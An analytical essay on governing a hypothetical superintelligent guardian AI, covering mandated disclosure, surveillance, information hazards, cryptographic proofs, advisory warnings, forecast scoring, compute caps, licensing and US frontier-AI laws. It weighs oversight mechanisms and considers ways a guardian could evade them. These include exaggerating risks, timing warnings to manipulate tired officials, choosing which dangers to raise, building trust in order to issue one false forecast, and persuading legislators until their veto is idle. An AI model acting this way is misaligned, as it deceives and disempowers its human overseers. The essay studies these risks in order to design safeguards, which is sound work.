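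The evidence on drinking water is better. From the late 1990s, American water suppliers had to tell their customers every year about any violations of the drinking-water rules. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead found that this reduced later violations by between 30 and 44 per cent. Households can rarely switch to another water company, so embarrassment or political pressure probably caused most of the reduction. But the suppliers already had legal limits to meet, and the letters publicised their failures to meet them, so the finding supports adding disclosure to a ban or a licence more than using disclosure alone.

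Publicity can also make people avoid the wrong things. Ho and colleagues cite research which concluded that published report cards for heart surgery reduced overall welfare because of how hospitals selected patients. A laboratory that had to publish its accidents might similarly give up difficult but valuable research, or stop recording small accidents.

### Does anyone read the form?

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, argue that mandated disclosure nearly always fails. They found several hundred disclosure laws in three American states, on subjects from mortgages to dog breeders. The research they surveyed showed that such laws mostly don't help people make better decisions. An Illinois law on loans, for example, specifies a paragraph about "the Rule of 78ths" that few borrowers could follow.

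They think the failure is built into the method because it depends on too many people. Lawmakers have to choose the right information, and companies have to report it properly. Customers then have to notice it, understand it and act on it. If each of these five steps succeeds 70 per cent of the time, all five succeed only about 17 per cent of the time. Disclosure can also do harm by replacing better regulation, since a legislature that has required a form may feel it has dealt with the problem. Ben-Shahar (2014), writing about the later book *More Than You Wanted to Know*, concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed".

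The best-known opposing view comes from Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, who argued in 2007 for "targeted transparency", which gives people simple information at the moment they make a decision. A letter grade on a restaurant door is an example, unlike 30 pages of mortgage terms. But according to Ho and colleagues, Fung, Graham and Weil used restaurant grading as their model case and relied entirely on the evidence from Los Angeles. In *TMI?*, a review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book, Bubb had already questioned why grades seemed to reduce illness more there than elsewhere.

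Other evidence suggests that presentation matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment with San Francisco and the review site Yelp, in which posting restaurants' hygiene scores on the site reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring ones by 12 per cent compared with the others. A special alert for the worst restaurants reduced it by a further 9 per cent, and restaurants that received one were less likely to receive another. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider ignore many cases in which disclosure seems to work. Ben-Shahar and Schneider are probably right about most long forms, but "cannot be fixed" is too strong given the results from Yelp and the water suppliers.

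Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument also concerns standard information for ordinary, busy people. A superintelligent guardian could read and understand every form, so reports to the guardian would avoid most of the failures they describe. But those failures also protect people, because a form that nobody reads gives nobody much power over the person who filled it in.

### From a form to a freedom tag

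If a laboratory declares that it holds smallpox, an inspector can open the freezer and check. Confirming that nobody else holds any is much harder. If 10,000 laboratories file reports, the guardian has to look everywhere else on Earth to be sure that the list is complete. Although the duty itself requires some paperwork from those laboratories, enforcing it could burden 8 billion people who have nothing to declare.

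Human regulators usually tolerate omissions. If a few factories fail to report to the Toxics Release Inventory, the rest of the data is still useful. A guardian trying to prevent plagues needs complete reporting, because an unreported vial is probably the dangerous one.

Bostrom (2019) describes a possible system of complete monitoring in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a human "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where there are enough other sensors, as in most buildings. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both software and people watch the officers for abuse.

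Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of global GDP if the tag cost about $140 per person a year. The total for 8 billion people would be about $1.1 trillion. If each tag raised one false alarm a year and each alarm took five minutes to review, about 330,000 full-time officers could handle them. A guardian could review the alarms itself, but then no human would be able to notice if it started looking for something else.

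Bostrom adds that the tag would plausibly pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. This is a strong reason to expect scope drift, since a guardian that ignored muggings would incur the full cost of the system for few of the savings. Bostrom acknowledges that such surveillance could help despots and make people more guarded and conventional. Even a system kept switched off until an emergency would risk what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

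*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* promises "minimally intrusive surveillance", but the minimum depends on the threat, so the promise sets no upper limit. To find one person growing a virus in a kitchen, the night watchman might need something close to a freedom tag. The post says, as a guess, that watching for bioterrorism is "ultimately not that hard", but it doesn't explain how the night watchman would do it.

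A guardian could find some omissions without watching anyone at home. Tax authorities compare what workers say they earned with what employers say they paid. Similarly, the makers of DNA machines could report every sale and the buyers every purchase. If the makers reported 5,000 sales and the buyers 4,998 purchases, the guardian would have two machines to look for. This wouldn't catch a seller and a buyer who both lied, or someone who built a machine from parts. People would have to decide in advance to accept such gaps and write that limit into the mandate, because a guardian that cared only about preventing catastrophes would want to close them all.

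Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, suggest a network of automatic monitors that reveals nothing to any human unless it detects something on an agreed list. They describe an early US National Security Agency experiment called ThinThread, which kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The agency cancelled it just before the attacks of September 2001 and later replaced it with a similar system that lacked these protections. The safeguards that lead people to accept surveillance may later be removed while the surveillance continues.

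ThinThread was meant to keep data from human officials. A guardian's monitors would also have to keep data from the guardian itself. An air sampler could do this if it checked for 20 listed viruses and reported only that it had found a match. But it would miss a virus that somebody had altered, and a sampler able to recognise new threats would need much of the guardian's own knowledge and judgement.

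### Facts that are dangerous to publish

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information. Suppose a guardian closes a laboratory because its staff have found a cheap way to make a common virus deadly. If the guardian fully explained the closure, everyone could learn the method. Even naming the virus would help someone who wanted to rediscover the method.

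A sensible mandate would let the guardian withhold some of its reasons, but the guardian could also use this permission to hide abuses. Suppose it intervenes 1,000 times in a year and needs to keep its reasons secret in 50 cases. If it also closes 20 laboratories for criticising it, it can classify those reasons too. The public would see 70 secret cases and could not tell that only 50 needed secrecy.

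In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb, despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, argued that letting a few experts declare subjects off-limits protected the people who built the weapons. Bostrom mentions a similar worry about any government that keeps justifying draconian measures with secret information. Morland worked out much of the secret from public sources, but no journalist could do the same if a guardian's reasons depended on science that no human had discovered.

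The guardian could still publish most of the facts about what it did. It could announce that it closed a particular laboratory on 3 May, under a particular clause of its mandate, without revealing how to make a plague. A small panel of scientists could hear the secret reasons in private. But if each of 12 members had a 1 per cent chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 11 per cent. A panel of three would be less likely to leak but easier to mislead.

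Bostrom suggests controlling surveillance through "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must agree before the system can operate, and each decision-maker sees only the information they legitimately need. For example, several governments might each hold part of the key to a database of dangerous research. This could stop any one government from misusing the database, but it would not restrain a guardian that had read the research before anyone encrypted it.

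The night-watchman post requires transparency only while people are building the system. It doesn't require the night watchman to explain its actions afterwards to the major powers or anyone else, including someone whose laboratory it destroyed.

### Proving a fact without showing the evidence

Cryptography can partly avoid the choice between publishing everything and keeping it secret. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Anna wants to prove to a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. The friend holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they were, and shows them again. Anna says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be about one in a million.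 After 20 correct answers, the friend can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

Computers can do something similar with data. A laboratory could prove that none of its DNA orders matched a list of dangerous sequences, without letting the guardian read the orders. Related methods could also keep the list secret from the laboratory. The guardian could prove that it had applied the same formula to every laboratory without publishing what it knew about each one. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of its secret reasons on the day it acted. If it released the reasons 20 years later, anyone could check them against the fingerprint to confirm that the guardian hadn't changed them.

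Many of these methods rely on mathematical problems that are too hard for existing computers but that a superintelligence might solve. Cryptographers can build some proofs so that even a prover with unlimited computing power has almost no chance of proving a falsehood, and others so that even a reader with unlimited computing power learns nothing about the hidden data. They probably can't provide both guarantees at once for every kind of statement, but people may not need both. The main danger is a false proof when a guardian proves something to people, and the loss of their secrets when they prove something to it. People would also have to run the checks on computers that the guardian didn't control.

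A more basic limit is that a proof covers only the data, which may be incomplete. A laboratory can prove that no listed virus appears in its inventory while keeping one in an unrecorded freezer. Somebody still has to search the building to rule that out, so cryptography can't remove the pressure towards surveillance.

The statement also has to be precise enough for a computer to check, such as "this laboratory ordered none of these 500 sequences" rather than "this laboratory is safe". A guardian could prove that it had closed only laboratories whose chance of causing a plague was above one in a thousand according to its model, but the proof wouldn't show that the model's estimates were right.

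## Advisory warnings

Warnings are arguably the safest of the six instruments, mainly because a guardian's mistakes do much less harm when nobody has to act on them. A mistaken warning doesn't make harmless conduct illegal. People can ignore a warning they think is wrong, or change their minds later if they believed it at first. A warnings-only mandate is also easy to check in one respect, because the guardian violates it as soon as it blocks or seizes anything.

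Warnings still have costs. Americans did not have to take shelter during tornado warnings, but *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that they spent an average of 234 million hours a year under county-wide warnings between 1996 and 2004, and values that time at $2.7 billion a year.

The argument assumes that people will act on correct warnings, remain free to reject incorrect ones, and have some way of telling them apart.

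### When three warnings in four are false

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado appears in the warned area while the warning is in force (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, *Cry Wolf Effect?*, 2019). Forecasters have long worried that false alarms will lead people to ignore warnings.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, looked for this effect in records of American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They found that tornadoes killed more people in places with many false alarms than similar tornadoes did elsewhere, as would be expected if false alarms make people complacent. When an area's false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between areas), expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 per cent higher.

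Simmons's *The Economic and Societal Impacts of Tornadoes* lists the controls in this line of research, including the tornado's strength, path length and time of day, and the population of the counties it hit. It also gives smaller estimates of 10 per cent for deaths and 9 per cent for injuries.

These studies count casualties, so they don't show whether people ignored the warnings. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), asked people within a month of a warning what they had done. A county's false-alarm ratio helped predict whether people took protective action, although it did not predict how common they thought false alarms were. But when Lim and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern states in 2016, the actual ratio did not predict their behaviour. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything,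 more likely to take shelter.

False alarms therefore probably cause some deaths, but warnings are still useful. Simmons estimates that a well-timed warning halves the expected deaths from a tornado, even though most warnings are false.

Following a guardian's warning could require much more than sheltering in a basement for half an hour. Suppose it advises a country to close its airports because there is a one in a thousand chance that a deadly virus has escaped. The advice is sensible if the virus could kill everyone, but about 999 out of 1,000 such warnings will be false alarms, and governments may stop following them after the first few.

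Unlike a guardian that could close the airports itself, one that depended on advice would need to protect its reputation, so it would have to save its warnings for serious cases. But the need to be believed would also give it a reason to exaggerate. If it knew that governments ignored any risk below 10 per cent, it might announce a risk of 20 per cent when it believed the risk was 1 per cent.

A terrorist would ignore a warning, so the guardian would have to warn the police instead. The police would then need their own legal grounds to search the suspect's house, and a court could later decide whether they had them. This is a valuable check, provided the police and judges sometimes disagree with the guardian.

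### Out-arguing world champions

AI systems are already better than expert humans at changing people's minds in text conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 AI models. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues.

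Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by about 8 points compared with a control group, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by nearly 11. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of one model's effect remained. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

The most persuasive methods tended to make the models less accurate. When a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o focused on facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The researchers estimated that the best combination of methods would move opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30 per cent of claims inaccurate. The errors seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. Telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

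A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. None of the 275 debaters and members of the public matched the AI systems' average. In a separate test with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate to Save the Children.

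AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

A temporary change of mind can have permanent results. Suppose a parliament of 100 members is voting on whether to close every laboratory that studies viruses, and only 40 are in favour. In the 2026 experiments, 48 per cent of the people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to AI. If a guardian persuaded the same share of the 60 opponents, about 29 would change sides and the law would pass by 69 votes to 31. The laboratories would already be closed by the time those members changed their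 minds again.

Politicians may be harder to persuade than paid survey volunteers, but a guardian would be far more capable than the models in these experiments, and it could talk to every member every day. It could obtain almost any law by persuasion, without giving an order. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) describes human authority in such a state as "intact in form and idle in force". It also argues that even an AI that sincerely valued human welfare could have a reason to bring this about, because influencing the few people able to overrule it need not hurt anyone.

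The guardian could steer governments through its warnings without lying. If the world faces 1,000 real dangers and governments have time to deal with only ten, whoever chooses the ten has a great deal of control over what governments do.

### Informing and manipulating

All good advice influences people, so influence alone can't be the objection to a guardian's advice. A doctor who gets her patient to quit smoking by explaining what it does to the lungs has informed him. If she gets him to quit by inventing an alarming test result, she has manipulated him, even though he may live longer for it. A defender of advisory guardians can reply that the mandate should allow a guardian to inform people but forbid it to manipulate them.

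Forbidding false statements wouldn't be enough. A guardian might call a minister at three in the morning with an accurate warning because it has worked out that she agrees to more when she is tired. Two questions catch more of these cases:

- **Would the listener have rejected the warning if it had been false?** If not, the evidence isn't what convinced them.
- **Would the warning still convince a listener who knew how the guardian had chosen its words and timing?** The minister would probably want to sleep before deciding.

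The evidence about current AI is discouraging on the first question. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate, so a false case might have convinced them just as well.

An experiment could test both questions. In an exercise, 300 officials consider whether to close a laboratory. The guardian warns the first 100 in whatever way it likes. The next 100 get a human editor's one-page summary of the warning, a reply from the guardian's best critics, and a week to make enquiries. The guardian also warns the last 100 in whatever way it likes, but the organisers have given it altered data that no longer support closure and told it to argue for closure anyway.

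Suppose 80 officials in the first group vote to close the laboratory, 50 in the second and 78 in the third. The difference between the first two groups suggests that the guardian's delivery, and the lack of time or opposition, accounted for 30 votes. The third group's result is worse because it suggests the evidence made almost no difference.

The experiment has weaknesses. A long conversation may win votes because it helps people understand the danger, so the organisers would need to test what each group had learned. A guardian that recognised the exercise could behave better than usual. If the science is too difficult for any human, the critics will have nothing useful to say, and the officials in every group will be deciding only whether to trust the guardian. The experiment can't detect a guardian that manipulates people through its choice of subjects.

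A simpler precaution is to limit the form of the advice. The mandate could allow one written page a day, addressed to everyone, and forbid private conversations. The result with short, slow messages suggests this would remove much of current AI's advantage. But a superintelligence might do far more with a page than current AI could, and a page leaves less room for evidence that people could check.

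### Scoring a forecaster

People who can't follow a forecaster's reasoning can still check how accurate its forecasts are. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Probability | What happened | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
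| A storm closes the port | 0.9 | It did (1) | 0.01 |
| Measles breaks out in the city | 0.7 | It didn't (0) | 0.49 |
| The reservoir overflows | 0.2 | It didn't (0) | 0.04 |

The average is 0.54 / 3 = 0.18. Somebody who knew nothing and gave every event a 50 per cent chance would score 0.25. Three forecasts are too few to show skill, but a few thousand would be enough.

The Brier score also penalises exaggeration. If an event has probability *p* and the forecaster announces *f*, the expected score is

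*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*²,

which is lowest when *f* equals *p*. A guardian that believes a flood has a 70 per cent chance and says so can expect to score 0.21. If it announces 90 per cent to frighten people, it can expect 0.25. Over many floods, this difference would show.

### Hurricanes in 2026

Hurricane forecasters have a record long enough for scoring, though they usually measure errors in distance and wind speed. AI supplies many of the best forecasts and people issue the warnings, an arrangement that a guardian's designers might copy.

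Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the company's AI model now predicts tropical cyclones three days ahead as well as earlier models could two days ahead. Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) compares it with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model's five-day forecasts of where storms would go were up to 30 per cent more accurate than the Center's, and its forecasts of their strength were about as good.

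Hurricane Isaias, which hit Florida in October, followed the same pattern. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that conventional models at first forecast a track towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly forecast the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The Hurricane Center's blend of models forecast the storm's strength more accurately.

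The Center's specialists still decide what to tell the public, partly because a model's forecast can swing back and forth every few hours, and a city can't keep starting and cancelling an evacuation. Lowry explains that the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. Specialists use live data from aircraft and satellites to judge a storm's current structure, which the Center's operations chief, Dan Brown, gives as another reason in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

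A guardian could likewise give its probabilities to a human agency, which would then issue the warnings. This would prevent the guardian from talking privately with ministers, and it would put people who understood the subject between the guardian and the public. The warnings would sometimes be less accurate.

Hurricane specialists can disagree with the AI model because they have other good models and can watch the storm themselves. They also have a reason to trust it, because they have seen it get the right answer many times. Meszaros reports that some of them are still uneasy because they don't know why it is right.

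### Warnings that nobody can score

Forecasters can always compare a hurricane forecast with the storm, because a hurricane follows the same path whether or not people evacuate. A warning about a laboratory can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose the guardian announces a 90 per cent chance that a worn seal will leak within a month, and the laboratory replaces the seal. Nothing leaks, so the guardian gets a poor score of 0.81. A critic who put the chance at 1 per cent gets a much better score of 0.0001, although the guardian's warning may have prevented the accident.

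The same problem arose with the "millennium bug", which programmers feared would make computers fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the repairs were necessary.

The guardian could give two forecasts instead, such as a 90 per cent chance of a leak if the laboratory keeps the old seal and 1 per cent if it fits a new one. This avoids the unfair score, but people can only test the forecast for the choice they made, so if they always follow the guardian's advice, they never find out what would have happened if they had ignored it. Sometimes they can get indirect evidence, for example by putting the old seal in a pressure chamber to see how soon it fails, but they can't run a test like that for a war that didn't start.

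Catastrophes are also too rare for scoring to work. Suppose the guardian puts the chance of a civilisation-ending plague at one in 1,000 each year, and a critic puts it at one in 100,000. Each year without such a plague, the critic scores better by only about a millionth. The penalty for exaggeration, which works well for floods, is therefore almost zero for the events the guardian exists to prevent.

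People could instead judge the guardian on common events, but its skill may not carry over to rare ones. Lowry reports that an AI hurricane model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts looked very promising in 2025, but its forecasts of storm strength were worse than a simple guess from past averages. If skill doesn't carry over from a storm's path to its strength, it may not carry over from storms to plagues. A dishonest guardian could also give accurate forecasts for years to build trust for a single false one.

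DeepMind's model was trained partly on records of nearly 5,000 past storms, which helped it predict even unusual ones, such as Hurricane Melissa in 2025, which strengthened very quickly before it hit Jamaica. No such records exist for a catastrophe that has never happened. A guardian would have to base its warning of one on theory, and the human agency that received the warning would have no record of similar forecasts to consult and no developing event to observe.

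People have heeded a warning of this kind before. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that gases from spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, which nobody had yet seen happen. Other chemists could repeat the laboratory work, and in 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed to cut production of the gases. The damage was gradual enough to measure before the worst had happened, and the chemistry was simple enough for other scientists to follow, but neither might be true of an engineered plague that a guardian warned about.

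## Training a rival AI under each of the six instruments

A guardian that could stop every invasion and every plague would still be vulnerable to another AI as capable as itself. Such a rival could defend an invading army, hide a bioterrorist or disable the guardian. Every guardian proposal therefore needs a rule about which AIs other people may build.

Suppose a Canadian company plans to train a system that would roughly match the guardian. It wants to use the system to design medicines and has no known hostile plans. The six instruments would treat this company very differently.

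### A cap on computation

A ban could cap the amount of computation anyone may use to build an AI system. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, proposes two limits. No AI output could depend on more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations in total (FLOP, the arithmetic steps that computers perform), and no AI system could run faster than 10²⁰ operations a second. No AI system had used as much computation as the first limit allows by March 2025, when this version of the essay appeared, so that limit would not have stopped anyone at the time.

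Aguirre wants prohibitions defined as crisply as possible, and a numerical cap is about as crisp as a definition gets. A guardian enforcing it wouldn't have to judge the company's motives or predict what its system would do. But computation is only a proxy for capability, as Aguirre says, and capability is only a proxy for risk. The cap could therefore block the Canadian system even if it is harmless, which would hurt the company and its future patients, or allow a dangerous system that stays under the limit, which would endanger everyone.

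Aguirre intends for governments to enforce the cap so that nobody builds a superintelligence. A guardian that enforced it instead would itself need to be exempt from the cap.

### Counting chips and computations

Software is easy to copy and hide, but the chips that train large AI systems are expensive and come from very few companies. According to Aguirre, one firm (ASML) makes the machines that etch the chips, and another (TSMC) manufactures the vast majority of them. Inspectors could start from the manufacturers' sales records and ask each buyer to account for its chips.

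Suppose the Canadian company declares 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. On Aguirre's rough figures, each performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running at full speed for a year, the chips would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, which is below the cap. With 100,000 chips, the company could reach the cap in 116 days. A chip count is therefore enough to show that a small site will stay under the cap for the year, but not that a large one will.

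Inspectors can check a company's declared chip count against its electricity use. At full load, 20,000 H100s draw about 14 megawatts before cooling, and 100,000 draw about 70. If the company declares 20,000 chips and its site draws 70 megawatts, inspectors know to look for more chips. They can't tell from the meter whether the chips are training a new system or answering customers' questions.

For that, inspectors need records from the chips. Each chip can hold a secret cryptographic key and use it to sign messages, which makes several checks possible:

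- **Location.** If a chip returns a signed message within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signals can't travel faster than light.
- **Connections.** A chip can refuse to work with any chip that isn't on an approved list, which limits the size of a cluster.
- **Metering.** A chip can stop after a set amount of computation until it receives a new permission.
- **Attested training.** The chips can produce cryptographic proof that a model came from particular code, data and computation.

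Aguirre thinks the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version. Attested training proves only what happened in the run the company declared, so inspectors would still have to establish what the chips were doing the rest of the time.

Metering could also restrain the guardian. The permission to continue could require signatures from, say, three of five governments. The guardian could not then by itself approve a run or switch off a data centre, unless it could forge the signatures.

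The cap weakens as AI research advances. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed to reach a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If large AI systems followed the same trend, after five years a developer could match a system trained with 10²⁷ operations using only about 10²⁵, or four months' work for 1,000 H100s. Hardware has also become about 30 per cent cheaper a year for the same performance. Together, the two trends would cut the price of a billion-dollar training run to less than $2 million in five years.

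Large training runs currently need very fast connections between chips, so they happen in big, conspicuous buildings. If researchers learn to train over slower connections, a developer could spread the work among many small sites that look like ordinary computer rooms.

The obvious response is to lower the cap and watch smaller sites. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed an international agreement with a cap of 10²⁴, a thousand times lower than Aguirre's. It would monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and prohibit some research, including work that would make the limits harder to verify. There is a good reason to prohibit that research, but a guardian would then have to observe more than the few hundred buildings it needs to watch to enforce a cap on large training runs. To stop people from discovering better algorithms, it would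 need to know what mathematicians are writing on their whiteboards.

### Stopping a run that endangers people

A rule protecting people's rights would forbid training an AI system that seriously endangers other people's lives. The nearest proposal is Aguirre's plan for liability. The developer of a highly capable, general and autonomous system would have to pay for any harm the system did, even after taking every reasonable care. Developers could avoid this strict standard by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Aguirre accepts that liability alone can't prevent large-scale disasters, so he also wants judges to be able to halt training that endangers the public.

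Some recent American laws, by contrast, rule out private lawsuits for violations. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, somebody who thinks a developer is breaking the law has to persuade the state to act.

Training a system doesn't usually hurt anyone, so the guardian would have to predict what the finished system would do. It would need to see the system's internal workings as well as the company's plans for it. If the guardian waits for clear evidence, it may no longer be able to stop the rival. If it acts on a mistaken prediction, the company loses years of work. Outsiders could check that the guardian had obeyed a side constraint against harming the engineers, and that the company had received a hearing and compensation, but they would struggle to check the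 prediction itself.

### Permits that companies can trade

Under a property regime, nobody could use more training computation than their permits allowed. Suppose the guardian issues 1,000 permits a year, each good for 10²⁵ operations. A drug company that needs three more could buy them from a university that doesn't need its own. The guardian would limit the world's total without deciding which projects deserved the computation.

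Tradable permits would not be enough to prevent rival AIs, because the danger depends on how many permits go into a single system. In a fishery, only the total matters much, since ten boats that catch a ton each do about as much damage as one boat that catches ten. But 1,000 AI systems trained with one permit each might all be harmless, while one system trained with all 1,000 could match the guardian. The regime would therefore also need to ban training a system with more than a set number of permits. That ban alone would prevent rivals, and the market would only determine who trained the harmless systems.

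Efficiency gains would be a problem for permits too. If developers needed 2.5 times less computation each year, the guardian would have to cut the permitted total by 60 per cent a year to keep the limit equally strict. Permits written as shares of the total, like fishing quotas, would allow this, but owners who had paid for them would resist every cut. A bad first allocation would harm newcomers and poor countries. Outsiders could check the register of permits fairly easily, but not whether the total was right.

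The guardian would also need computation. If it bought permits, it would be bidding against the companies it regulated, and if it issued itself free permits, it would have an advantage no competitor could match.

### ControlAI's three licences

A licensing rule would say that nobody may train a system above a certain size until the guardian approves. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from a group that campaigns against superintelligence, shows what this might involve. It would turn national AI safety institutes into regulators that issue three kinds of licence:

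- **Training.** Developers would need a licence for any run above 10²⁵ operations. They would have to submit detailed plans for reducing risk, including how to shut the system down.
- **Computing.** Cloud companies and data centres would need one if they operated above 10¹⁷ operations a second, which is about 100 H100s. They would have to track their hardware and know who their customers were.
- **Applications.** Developers who built on a licensed model would need one too, but approval would be automatic unless they significantly increased its capabilities.

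The guardian would see far more of the Canadian company under this scheme than under a cap, because it would read the company's plans and follow the system before, during and after training. Mistaken refusals would mostly hurt applicants, but the scheme would also place some burden on a data centre with 100 chips, even if it never trained anything. People could more easily check whether an applicant had crossed a threshold than whether its safety plan should have satisfied the regulator.

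The Canadian company couldn't get a licence anyway, because ControlAI would prohibit any system that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, and any AI that improves other AIs. A developer who broke these rules could lose its licences, have its systems deleted and face prosecution. A night watchman would break both rules, because it is a superintelligence with a duty to improve itself.

ControlAI's regulator remains a proposal. New York and Illinois have adopted a requirement that is closer to registration than to licensing. From January 2027, no large developer may develop or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a statement and paying a fee. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, but includes no evidence that the model is safe.

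### Three state laws

A disclosure rule would let anyone train a very large AI system but require them to describe its risks and report serious incidents. Three American states have passed such laws, all of which concentrate on companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

| Law | Position in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Independent audit |
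|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 15 days | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; registration is open | 72 hours | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits start a year later | 72 hours | Every year from 2028 |

Each law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Fines for a first violation can't exceed $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. On 17 November, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

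Illinois is the only one of the three to require outside audits. Its General Assembly gave auditors access to unredacted documents and barred developers from making payment depend on the result. Developers may still stop auditors from copying documents or taking them away. They may also redact the published report to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe the kind of material they redacted and explain why.

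Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reporting to verification, which is fair but incomplete. The auditor verifies that the developer has met the law's requirements, but the main requirement is a framework that the developer writes for itself, so a company that promises little in its framework can pass easily.

These laws would reveal little about the Canadian company, even if it moved to Chicago. It would have to publish a report on a model only if it gave outsiders access to it. If it kept a superintelligence for its own use, it would send the state a summary of the risks every three months, and the public would have no right to see that summary. The laws also don't cover governments, though the night watchman's designers worry most about a race between the United States and China.

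### Why legislators chose disclosure

Legislators tried stricter rules first. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have created a state board for frontier models and required safety protocols before training began, but the governor vetoed it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the later focus on transparency partly to the controversy over that bill. To meet opposition, SB 53's drafters dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

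New York also weakened its law. The RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 prohibited the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to a legal summary on JD Supra. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the governor thought the bill too vague, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act into line with California's law.

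Uncertainty is another reason for disclosure. The California committee describes an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may prove useless but waiting for proof may leave no time to act. Disclosure at least produces evidence, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that it is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

It also requires little of companies and governments. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that much of SB 53 codifies what major developers already claim to do. A licensing agency would need people able to judge a frontier model, and New York's governor announced the first full-time employee of the state's AI office only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The federal government has also actively opposed states' attempts to regulate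 frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

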